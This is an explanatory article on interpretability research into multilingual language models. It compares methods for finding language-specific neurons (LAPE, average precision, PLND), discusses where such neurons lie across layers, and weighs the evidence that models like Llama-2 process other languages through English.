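# Language-specific neurons and the translate-reason-translate account of multilingual language models

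## What do researchers look at inside a multilingual language model?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Suppose someone types "Quelle est la capitale du Royaume-Uni ?" into Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, and the model answers "Londres". *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, reports that its training text was 89.70% English and 0.16% French, with another 8.38% in no identified language, including program code. That is about 560 English tokens for every French one (a token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which the model reads and writes). The whole training run covered two trillion tokens, so about three billion were French. This gave the model plenty of French to learn from, but nobody built a French part into it.

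Researchers study two main ideas about how such a model handles different languages. The first is that some neurons serve particular languages. For example, a small set responds mainly to French, and switching it off harms the model's French far more than its other languages. The second is that the middle layers may work in something close to English, so that the model shifts a French question toward English and then shifts the answer back to French. Either idea could be true without the other. The second has larger practical stakes, as Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. Working through English could carry English vocabulary, grammar and metaphors into every other language. Otherwise, something else has to explain how the model does so well with so little data in those languages.

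Researchers call a model like Llama-2 English-centric. Whether newer models are English-centric too is harder to establish, because developers seldom publish the language mix of their training text. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it indirectly by having each open model generate 100,000 sequences from an empty prompt and counting the languages that came out. For Llama-2, whose true mix is public, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the real one (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). By this measure, widely used open models still lean much further toward English than Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that is about 40% English. They also gave models the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and Qwen3-32B, a newer Chinese model, solved 95.6% of them in English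 and 74.4% in Swahili.

### From the question to the answer

The model first cuts the question into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama-2 has 32,000 entries. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest version, Llama-2-7B. These vectors then pass through 32 layers. The vector that travels through the layers at one token position is the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of Wendler and colleagues, the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$ is

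$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $f_j$ is everything that layer $j$ computes. The function takes in the current position and all earlier ones, never later ones.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. At the question mark, for example, it can collect what the model has computed at "capitale" and "Royaume-Uni". The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, and most studies look for neurons there. Feed-forward blocks held about two thirds of all parameters in the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

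After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, perhaps the first piece of "Londres", appends it to the text and runs again for the next piece. No part of this design is labelled "French", so the preference for "Londres" over "London" must be encoded in the same vectors and weights as everything else the model learned in training.

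### What counts as one neuron

The feed-forward block of early transformers had two weight matrices with a simple cut-off between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate, and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted one of these, SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. With $x$ for the vector that enters the block, the formula is

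$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \left(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_1) \otimes xW_3\right)W_2$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \sigma(z)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Neuron $k$ is the $k$-th entry of the vector in the brackets. Column $k$ of $W_1$ measures how closely the incoming vector matches some pattern, and Swish turns the match into a gate value. Column $k$ of $W_3$ gives a second number, which is multiplied by the gate value. The neuron adds row $k$ of $W_2$, scaled by this product, to the residual stream.

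Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count a neuron as active on a token when its gate value is above zero. This cutoff is a convention, since an "inactive" neuron in Llama-2 can still affect the output, whereas in the older design it contributed nothing. Swish gives negative values for negative inputs, down to about −0.28, and the second factor they are multiplied by can be large.

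Other studies count neurons differently. Tang and colleagues find about 352,000 in Llama-2-7B, or some 11,000 per layer. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,359,872 for the same model, which matches the total from counting every output of all seven weight matrices in each layer, including those in attention. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as any single row or column of a parameter matrix. One per cent of the neurons therefore covers a different amount of the model from paper to paper. Below, "neuron" means one hidden unit of a feed-forward block, unless a study counts attention as well.

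### The instruments

**Perplexity** measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spreads its bets evenly over ten tokens every time has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has 1. Raw levels compare badly across languages, because the vocabulary cuts some languages into many more pieces than others. The useful number is the change: how far French perplexity rises after an intervention, set beside the rise for English or Spanish.

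**Switching off** neurons is the most common intervention. Tang and colleagues set the activations of chosen neurons to zero while the model runs, and Zhao and colleagues set the neurons' weights to zero. Both also switch off randomly chosen neurons for comparison, because a drop in French performance could otherwise simply be the effect of damaging any part of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and consider it slightly more principled to replace the activation with its average over a dataset. They also warn that either operation tends to push the model further from its normal states than the patching method described below, so some of the damage may come from the unusual state itself.

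**The logit lens** applies the output matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as though that layer were the last, without changing the model. This is possible because the residual stream vector has the same length at every layer. Wendler and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt that gives Llama-2-7B the French word "fleur" and asks for the Chinese one. The last layer correctly ranks "花" first, but the lens gives "flower" at intermediate layers, although no English appears in the task.

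That reading makes the second idea worth testing, but it has limits. The lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary, so a state that represented the concept of a flower in no particular language would still appear as some word. Assigning that word to a language can also be difficult. For example, "an" is a common token in English, French and German, which is why Wendler and colleagues built prompts whose right answer belongs to only one language. Finally, the lens doesn't show whether later layers use what it displays.

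**Activation patching** tests what information a model's internal activations carry by copying them from one run to another. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites some activations with the saved ones. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the second prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". Researchers can locate the parts of the model that deal with the landmark by copying activations from "The Louvre is in". To find where the model represents the language, they can instead copy activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, which keeps the landmark the same.

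The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run that works into one that fails shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting just one has no effect, but restoring just one in a failing run brings the behaviour back.

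**Steering** also changes activations during a run, but to change the output, here usually its language. Tang and colleagues raise a language's neurons to their average activation on text in that language, while Kojima and colleagues overwrite them with the median value. The practical motive is to reduce off-target output, meaning answers in a language other than the one expected. Some authors call this language confusion, and it is common in English-centric models. Zhao and colleagues did not use the chat version of Llama-2 because it replied in English whatever the language of the question. The largest base version, which has had no chat training, did better in the tests of Tang and colleagues but still answered only 73% of French questions in French and 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian. The answer "Londres" in the opening example is therefore more likely than not, but far from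 guaranteed.

### Responding to a language and being needed by it

The easiest thing to measure about a neuron is when it fires. Researchers can find a neuron that fires on French but not on German by running text in both languages through the model and counting how often each neuron fires. This isn't enough to establish that the model needs the neuron for French.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that activate almost only on French text in Pythia, a family of small research models. Fixing such a neuron at zero raised the prediction loss on French (the logarithm of perplexity) by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Such a neuron is one of about 12,000 in the smaller model and one of about 524,000 in the larger one, so the damage shrank roughly in line with the neuron's share of the network. Larger models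 probably spread the work over many neurons, which is why later studies switch off hundreds or thousands at a time.

Redundancy can also hide a component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that do little until another component fails, then make up for part of the lost effect (about 70% in one measured case). A neuron may therefore help the intact model process French but seem dispensable when it is removed.

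It can be hard to tell exactly what a neuron responds to. The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues described also fired on French names in text that was not French. Because researchers often average activations over whole sentences, a neuron that responds only to French nouns can look like one that responds to French in general. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so switching one off removes more than the language.

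A search for selective neurons will also miss a neuron that fires equally in every language, even though that neuron may be indispensable for French. To show that a set of neurons is needed for French in particular, a researcher has to remove them and find that the model gets worse at French but mostly not at other languages, and that removing a comparable set does much less harm.

### Where the question came from

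Work on multilingual models before 2024 mostly studied encoders such as mBERT, which turn text into vectors for tasks like classification and do not write replies. Researchers mostly wanted to know what languages share. Kojima and colleagues report that they searched for neurons that respond across languages and paid little attention to those that respond to only one. Wendler and colleagues summarise evidence that the early layers of encoders do language-specific processing and the later layers use a space common to all languages.

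Kojima and colleagues argue that a model that generates text has to recover the particular language at the end in order to write in it, so language-specific components should matter more than in an encoder. Gurnee and colleagues had already found their French neurons, but French was only one of more than a hundred features they looked for. Between February and April 2024, four papers made language their main subject. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether Llama-2 passes through English. Tang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Kojima and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons, and Zhao's group linked theirs to a staged account of the whole process, which they named MWork. Each of these three groups selected neurons by a different rule. Tang's group scored neurons by how few languages activate them (LAPE), Zhao's by how much a layer's output changes without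 them (PLND), and Kojima's by how well a neuron's output distinguishes one language from the rest.

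## How is a language-specific neuron found?

Two of the three selection rules, LAPE and the average precision rule that Kojima's group used, compare languages with one another, while PLND treats each language separately. This difference affects which neurons are labeled "French neurons" and how many there are.

### LAPE

Tang and colleagues sampled Wikipedia articles until they had 100 million tokens in each of seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They ran this text through the model and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron fired, separately for each language. Call this share $p_k$, the neuron's firing probability in language $k$. They then divided each probability by the neuron's total over all languages, so that the results add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

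$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Entropy measures how even a distribution is. It ranges from zero, for a neuron that fires in only one language, to the natural logarithm of the number of languages (1.95 for seven), for a neuron that fires equally often in all of them.

Take a neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens, 15% of Spanish ones, 5% of Chinese ones and 5% of Japanese ones. These probabilities add up to 0.85, so the normalised values are 0.706, 0.176, 0.059 and 0.059. The entropy is

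$$0.246 + 0.306 + 0.167 + 0.167 \approx 0.89$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An even spread over the four languages would give 1.39. A neuron that fires equally often in Chinese and Japanese and never in the other two would score 0.69, so LAPE ranks it as more language-specific than the French one. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* points out, that 2025 paper being one of several to adopt LAPE, a neuron that several languages share still counts as specific to them if its score is low enough.

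The score depends only on the ratios between a neuron's firing rates in different languages. If the French neuron fired a hundred times less often in every language, on 0.6% of French tokens, 0.15% of Spanish ones and so on, its entropy would still be 0.89. A neuron that fired on a single token out of the 700 million would score zero, the best possible result. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such low scores as trivial.

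Tang and colleagues therefore added an activity threshold. They pooled the firing probabilities of all neurons in all languages and took the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of them exceed. In Llama-2-70B, the largest version of the model, this is 0.515, so a neuron has to fire on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language to qualify. A qualifying neuron counts as specific to every language in which it exceeds the threshold. The neuron in the example exceeds it only in French.

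The method then keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the model's neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applies LAPE to newer models and 21 languages, and also filters out weakly active neurons before ranking the rest. The 1% is a convention, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* uses 5%. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still uses the LAPE formula unchanged.

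A threshold near one half is high, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports similar values for other models, with 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. LAPE can therefore find only neurons that respond to a large part of the text in a language. It would miss a neuron that fired only on French subjunctives, even though that neuron would be highly specific to French, because subjunctives make up far less than half of French text.

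### Average precision

Kojima and colleagues treat every neuron as a detector for one language and measure how good a detector it is. They took 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens of a text, which gives one number per neuron and text. To score a neuron for French, they label the 500 French texts as positive and the other 2,500 as negative, then sort all 3,000 by the neuron's number, highest first. If $r_i$ is the position of the $i$-th French text in the sorted list, average precision is

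$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

Each fraction is the share of French texts among the first $r_i$ in the list. If the French texts fill the top 500 places, the score is 1. If the neuron's output is unrelated to French, they are spread evenly through the list and the score is about 0.17, their share of the whole collection. If the French texts fill the bottom 500 places, the score is about 0.09.

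The technique was first used to find neurons for particular words and concepts. The original version used each neuron's highest output in a text and kept only the top-ranked neurons. Kojima's group used the average output instead, because they wanted neurons that respond throughout a text. They also kept the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons along with the 1,000 highest.

The low scorers count because a neuron that is always at its lowest on French text identifies French as reliably as one that is always at its highest. When its value is negative, such a neuron subtracts its row of $W_2$ from the residual stream, which can push the prediction toward French just as well as adding a row can.

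Kojima and colleagues tested this by steering the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open model with a more even mix of training languages than Llama-2. When the model wrote from an empty prompt, 12.3% of its texts were in the target language, averaged over the six languages. Overwriting the top 1,000 neurons with their typical values for that language raised this to 55.0%, overwriting the bottom 1,000 raised it to 59.5%, and overwriting both raised it to 92.7%. For Chinese, the share was 1% with only the top group overwritten and 89% with only the bottom group overwritten. The combined set has twice as many neurons, which may account for part of its advantage, but the bottom group did at least as well on average as the top group, which has the same number of neurons.

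Average precision depends only on how the neuron's activation ranks the texts, so a tiny difference in activation can produce a perfect score. A neuron that averages 0.0101 on every French text and 0.0100 on all others gets a perfect score for French, yet it contributes almost the same negligible amount in every language. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the neuron.

The method also gives every language 2,000 neurons, so it cannot show whether one language has more than another. Kojima and colleagues found that no two languages shared more than 5% of their neurons in a small multilingual model, XGLM-564M, but the scoring partly explains this low overlap. A neuron that responds equally to Chinese and Japanese gets a mediocre score for both, because Japanese texts that strongly activate it count as errors when the target is Chinese. LAPE has no such penalty, and using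 it, Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in Llama-2 overlapped.

### PLND

Zhao and colleagues measure what a layer would produce without the neuron. They feed the model a text $c$, take the vectors $h_i$ that enter layer $i$, and compute the layer's output twice, once normally and once with all the neuron's weights at zero. The size of the difference is the neuron's importance for that text:

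$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \left\lVert T_{i}^{\setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $T_i$ is the layer and $T_i^{\setminus N}$ is the same layer without neuron $N$. For a collection $C$ of texts in one language, the method selects

$$\left\{ N : \mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) \geq \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } c \in C \right\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed threshold. One text on which the neuron has little effect is enough to exclude it.

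Removing neurons one by one would take far too long, so Zhao and colleagues compute the effects in parallel. This is easy in a feed-forward block because the block's output is a sum with one term per hidden unit. Removing a unit removes only its own term, and a single pass through the block gives the size of every term. The sign is ignored, so a unit with a large negative value counts as much as one with a large positive value.

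The calculation takes more steps for attention. An attention layer compares positions by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors, then turns the scores into weights that determine how much each position takes from the others. Removing one column of the query matrix subtracts a known amount from every score. Zhao and colleagues recompute the weights from the new scores and use the change in the weights to approximate the change in the layer's output. They treat the key matrix the same way. For the value matrix, which holds the content passed between positions, they can use the simpler feed-forward calculation.

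Neither formula refers to a second language. When the target is French, the collection $C$ contains only French texts, and the rule does not test whether a neuron matters less for Chinese. Suppose a neuron helps the model track where sentences end and contributes heavily to every text in every language. It would be included in the French, Chinese and Russian sets. Excluding it would require another condition, such as that the neuron's importance falls below the threshold on texts in other languages.

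Other researchers have used baseline rules that do not compare languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compares LAPE with a rule that selects any neuron whose activation stays above zero throughout every sentence in a language, and reports that this rule produces large sets that share many neurons across languages. Tang and colleagues selected neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens. Switching off these neurons produced no clear pattern by language, but switching off the LAPE neurons produced one.

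Zhao and colleagues examined the neurons that their method selects for every language, which make up 0.02% of the model. They tested Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems. Switching off each language's selected neurons, except those in the attention of the middle layers, lowered average accuracy outside English from 26.3% to 18.3% and left English at about 46%. When they left on the neurons common to all languages, the non-English average was 18.7%. The common neurons therefore do not seem to be general reasoning machinery in the parts of the model that this experiment covered. This conclusion does not extend to middle-layer attention, where switching off the selected neurons damaged performance in English as well.

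Because a neuron must matter on *every* text, adding texts can remove neurons from the set but never add any. Zhao and colleagues used 180,000 texts for English, 50,000 for French and 20,000 each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian. At the same threshold, an English neuron had to pass nine times as many tests as a Chinese one.

PLND comes closer than LAPE or average precision to measuring what a neuron does, because it removes the neuron instead of only recording its activations. But it measures the effect on a single layer, and later layers may be unaffected by the change or compensate for it.

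### What each method selects and misses

The differences are easiest to see on imaginary neurons. The table below applies the three rules to six of them.

| Behaviour of the neuron | LAPE | Average precision | PLND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on most French tokens and few others | Selected for French | Selected for French | Selected for French if its effect is large on every French text |
| Has a large and equal effect on all texts in all languages | Missed | Missed | Selected for every language |
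| Fires on most Chinese and Japanese tokens and few others | Selected for both | Probably missed | Selected for both if its effect is large enough |
| Fires on most tokens in all languages, but more strongly in French | Missed | Selected for French | Selected wherever its effect clears the threshold |
| Fires in every language except French | Missed | Selected for French, among the bottom 1,000 | Depends on the size of its effect, whatever the sign |
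| Fires only on one rare French word | Missed | Probably missed | Missed |

LAPE can identify a language-specific neuron only by its activity in a language, so it misses a neuron that is silent only in French. Such a neuron is active in six of the seven languages, which gives it an entropy of 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95.

LAPE's results also depend on which languages are compared, a limitation that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons that Swedish shares with Danish, about three quarters of each language's total. If Swedish were the only Scandinavian language in a study, a neuron that fires equally often in Swedish, Danish and Norwegian and in no other language would have zero entropy and look purely Swedish. If all three were included, its entropy would rise to 1.10, and LAPE might no longer select it. Average precision also depends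 on the comparison languages, because the neuron's activations on Danish and Norwegian would count as false positives. The PLND set for Swedish would stay the same, because its calculation uses no other language.

### Why does English have so few neurons?

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in Llama-2-70B. This total is just their 1% quota of the model's 2.29 million neurons, but how it divides among the languages is informative. The table gives each language's count in Llama-2-70B and in the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, next to its share of the training text. The BLOOM counts are sums of Tang and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures.

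| Language | Share of Llama-2 training text | Neurons in Llama-2-70B | Share of BLOOM training text | Neurons in BLOOM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |
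| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | 0.00% | not tested |

The Llama-2 counts add up to about 34,500, because a neuron can belong to several languages. On average each one belongs to 1.5.

English, with nine tenths of the training text, has by far the fewest language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it is the dominant language in the model. Results from BLOOM give this some support. Languages with more training text there have fewer neurons, from English with the most text to Indonesian with the least. The exception is Vietnamese, which has fewer neurons than Chinese despite having about a sixth as much text.

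The other six languages in Llama-2 fit this pattern less well. Indonesian has about a fifth as much training text as French but about the same number of neurons. Vietnamese has the fewest neurons of the six, although only Indonesian has less text. Something other than the amount of text must also affect the counts, possibly the writing system. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, while their overlap figures imply fewer than 400 each for Swedish and Danish. Chinese is far more common online than Danish, so it should have fewer neurons if more training text reduced the number.

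The measure itself could also produce the low English count. A neuron that fires on 60% of English tokens and 30% of the tokens in each of the other six languages responds to English twice as often as to any other language. But its entropy is 1.91 out of a possible 1.95, so LAPE would never select it. LAPE selects a neuron as English-specific only if it almost never fires on the other languages. Such neurons may be rare in a model whose training text was about 90% English. The model had little data for developing separate French or Indonesian neurons, so it would make sense for these languages to reuse neurons that developed for English, which LAPE would then exclude. English text seldom triggers neurons that handle French spelling or Chinese characters, so LAPE can still select those.

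Tang and colleagues looked for evidence of English dominance in the models' sentence vectors. For each language, they subtracted the language's average vector from each sentence vector and added the average vector of a target language. They then measured how similar the result was to the vector of the same sentence in the target language. In Llama-2-70B, similarity was highest when English was the target, while in BLOOM it was high for several targets, including English and Chinese. They conclude that languages with little data align with English. This is plausible, but it fits both explanations of the neuron count. If French and Indonesian sentences end up in a form close to English, they should activate many of the same neurons as English, and LAPE would exclude those neurons because they respond to several languages.

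The finding that English has few neurons of its own may depend on the method. Using PLND, Zhao and colleagues conclude that English has a "predominant number" of language-specific neurons in Mistral and in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama-2. They infer this from the small overlap between English and the other languages, not from a direct count, and their rule also includes neurons that every language needs. Even so, two methods applied to closely related models put English at opposite ends of the ranking.

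*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct test. Its method compares the full range of a neuron's activations across languages, including negative values. In Llama-3.1-8B, neutralising the neurons that LAPE assigns to English did no measurable damage to English. Neutralising the English neurons that the new method selects raised the model's prediction loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by more than four. Some of these neurons differ from the rest mainly in their negative activations, which LAPE treats as inactivity.

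This was a different model from Llama-2-70B, and a dominant language may also need fewer neurons of its own. But the count of 836 cannot show that, because it is the number of neurons that fire on more than half of English tokens and on few enough tokens in the other six languages to fall in the lowest 1%. That number may have little to do with how many neurons the model needs for English.

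## In which layers do language-specific neurons lie?

In 2024, Tang's and Kojima's groups both reported that language-specific neurons are concentrated near the input and output of a model, with few in between. Later papers often repeat this as a general fact about language models. The pattern fits Llama-2 fairly well but other models less well, and it doesn't mean that the middle layers lack information about which language is being processed.

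### The U shape in Llama-2

Tang and colleagues counted the LAPE neurons in each of the 80 layers of Llama-2-70B and described the distribution as a skewed U. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. These figures seem to count a neuron once for each language it is associated with, because the second layer's counts for the seven languages add up to 6,884. The number of distinct LAPE neurons in that layer must be smaller.

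The table below adds up their layer-by-layer counts for four models, again counting a shared neuron once per language.

| Model | Number of layers | First two layers | Rest of the first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 26% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 22% | 11% | 66% |
| BLOOM-7B | 30 | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

In all three Llama-2 models, language-specific neurons have a narrow peak at the input and a much broader one toward the output. BLOOM-7B has no early peak. Its first 20 layers account for 74 of the 6,070 counts, and its last three account for 73%. So a multilingual model doesn't need an early peak, at least as LAPE measures it.

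The late rise in Llama-2-70B is also less smooth than a U shape suggests. The count jumps from 110 in layer 47 to more than 400 in layer 48, reaches about 760 in layers 60 and 61, drops to about 360 by layer 68, and then climbs to more than 1,800 in each of the last two layers. French, Spanish and Indonesian account for most of the peak around layer 60. In layer 61 they have 178, 180 and 211 neurons, while Chinese has 57 and Japanese 47. In the last layer, Chinese has 484 and Japanese 438, while the other three have about 200 each. The writing system may explain this difference, because the last layers prepare the choice of a token, and French, Spanish and Indonesian share an alphabet with English while Chinese and Japanese do not.

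To explain the U-shaped distribution of language-specific neurons, Tang and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B the same questions in several languages, computed one vector per question at each layer, and measured how similar the vectors of translations were. Similarity rises quickly over the first layers, peaks, then gradually falls to a low value at the output. It is lower in layers with more language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues infer that the early neurons help bring different languages into a shared form and the late ones help turn that form into the words of one language.

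The two curves fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. They come from a single model, and the similarity curve covers only translations. That curve would also rise if all sentence vectors became more alike in the middle of the model, regardless of meaning. A second curve for unrelated sentences would show how much of the rise comes from shared meaning. BLOOM-7B would be a good test case, because any early rise in similarity there would have to happen without language-specific neurons of the kind LAPE selects.

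### Do other methods and models give the same shape?

Kojima and colleagues used average precision to score neurons in eight versions of XGLM, BLOOM and Llama-2, ranging from 560 million to 13 billion parameters. They report that both the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each language lie mostly in the first and last few layers. The 1,000 neurons with intermediate scores, whose output is a poor predictor of whether a text is in the target language, lie mostly in the middle layers.

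To put numbers on the shape, they fitted a beta distribution to the neurons' positions. This is a curve over the depth of the model, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, with two parameters:

$$p(x) \propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$$

The neurons cluster at the input if $\alpha$ is below 1 and at the output if $\beta$ is below 1, so a U-shaped distribution requires both. In all three sizes of XGLM, both parameters are below 1 for every language. But in Llama-2-7B, $\alpha$ is 1.37 for the highest-scoring French neurons and 1.76 for the Spanish ones, so these languages have a late peak but no early one. Chinese has an $\alpha$ of 0.48 and an early peak. According to the fitted curves, the average Spanish neuron in this group lies about 75% of the way through the model and the average Chinese neuron about 41%.

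LAPE gives a different result for French in the same model, placing about a fifth of the French neurons in the first layer. The two methods' results also seem to differ for BLOOM, though model size might explain this. Kojima and colleagues find an early peak for the languages in BLOOM's training mix, but the peak weakens as the model grows, and the largest version they tested has 3 billion parameters. For Spanish, $\alpha$ rises from 0.52 in the smallest version to 0.65 and then 0.95, where the curve is almost flat near the input. If this trend continues, the 7-billion-parameter version that Tang and colleagues tested might have little or no early peak under either method.

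Using PLND, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of selected neurons drops in the middle layers in attention but stays about level in the feed-forward blocks. LAPE, which examines only feed-forward blocks, instead finds a U-shaped distribution there. The selection rules probably explain the difference, because PLND also selects neurons that matter for every language, and these could fill the middle feed-forward blocks where LAPE finds almost no language-specific neurons. Kojima and colleagues counted attention and feed-forward outputs together, so their results don't show which of the two produces the overall shape.

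Studies of newer models mostly find the late peak without the early one. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in models such as Llama-3.1-8B and found that language-specific neurons cluster in the deeper layers. Because they used nearly the same rule as Tang's group, the difference more likely comes from the models or the languages than from the method.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, all of which had been through instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute value of its activation on each kind of text, then divided each average by the sum of all four to get a share. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each kind.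 They then took the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each kind of text, after excluding a few that are extremely active on all of them.

The Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers of all three models, while the English and code neurons are spread more evenly across layers. Compared with switching off random neurons, switching off one group raised the prediction loss on its own kind of text by an average of 1.82 nats in the smallest model and 3.37 in the largest. The average effect on the other kinds of text was close to zero.

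Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the early, language-specific processing into a representation that all languages share. Their evidence is thin, because they did not test the same models before instruction tuning, and they call their comparison with Tang's results indirect, since both the models and their training differ. BLOOM-7B also lacks the early peak, even though it has had no instruction tuning. The even spread of English neurons also depends on the method. Armstrong and colleagues select 2% of all neurons for English, however weak the preference. LAPE selects only 836 in Llama-2-70B, or 0.04%, and about three quarters of those are in the first two and last four layers.

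### Language identity in every layer

If the middle layers have few language-specific neurons, they may represent a sentence in a way that no longer depends on its language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested this in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At every layer, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each sentence. They then averaged the sentence vectors of each language to find its centre, and checked which of the three centres each sentence was closest to.

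At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98.4% and 99.9% of sentences in each of the three languages were closest to the centre of their own language. If language made no difference in a layer, the three versions of a sentence would be about equally far from each centre. The lowest share in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. When Martins and Dunn repeated the test on transcripts of TED talks, the lowest share was 92.1%, for French in layer 3. Both low points are near the input, where a U shape would lead one to expect the clearest separation.

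They also trained a classifier at each layer to identify a sentence's language from its averaged vector, using 5,000 sentences in each of more than 200 languages. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions of that language that are correct. The average F1 was 0.91 at layer 1 and between 0.88 and 0.90 at all later layers. Thai, the only language in the collection with its script, scored about 1.00 at every layer. Hindi scored about 0.75 because the classifier confused it with other languages in the same script.

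These results are compatible with there being almost no language-selective neurons in the middle layers. One reason is that each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Once the early layers have added a signal that marks a sentence as French, it can pass through the middle layers without any French neurons there to maintain it.

Second, a large number of slight preferences can identify a language even if no single neuron does. Suppose that each of the 2,048 numbers in a sentence vector is a little higher on average in French than in Spanish, by a tenth of its standard deviation, and that the numbers vary independently. Guessing the language from one of them would be right about 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is

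$$0.1 \times \sqrt{2048} \approx 4.5$$

and choosing the nearer centre would be right about 99% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to neurons. LAPE would select none with such slight preferences, because their entropy would be almost at the maximum.

Armstrong and colleagues provide a real example of this, with academic subjects in place of languages. A simple classifier identified a question's subject, such as biomedicine or the humanities, from the model's activations with more than 85% accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons in their three models had a share above 60% for any subject, while between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded that threshold for languages and code. Information can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations even when no neurons are dedicated to it.

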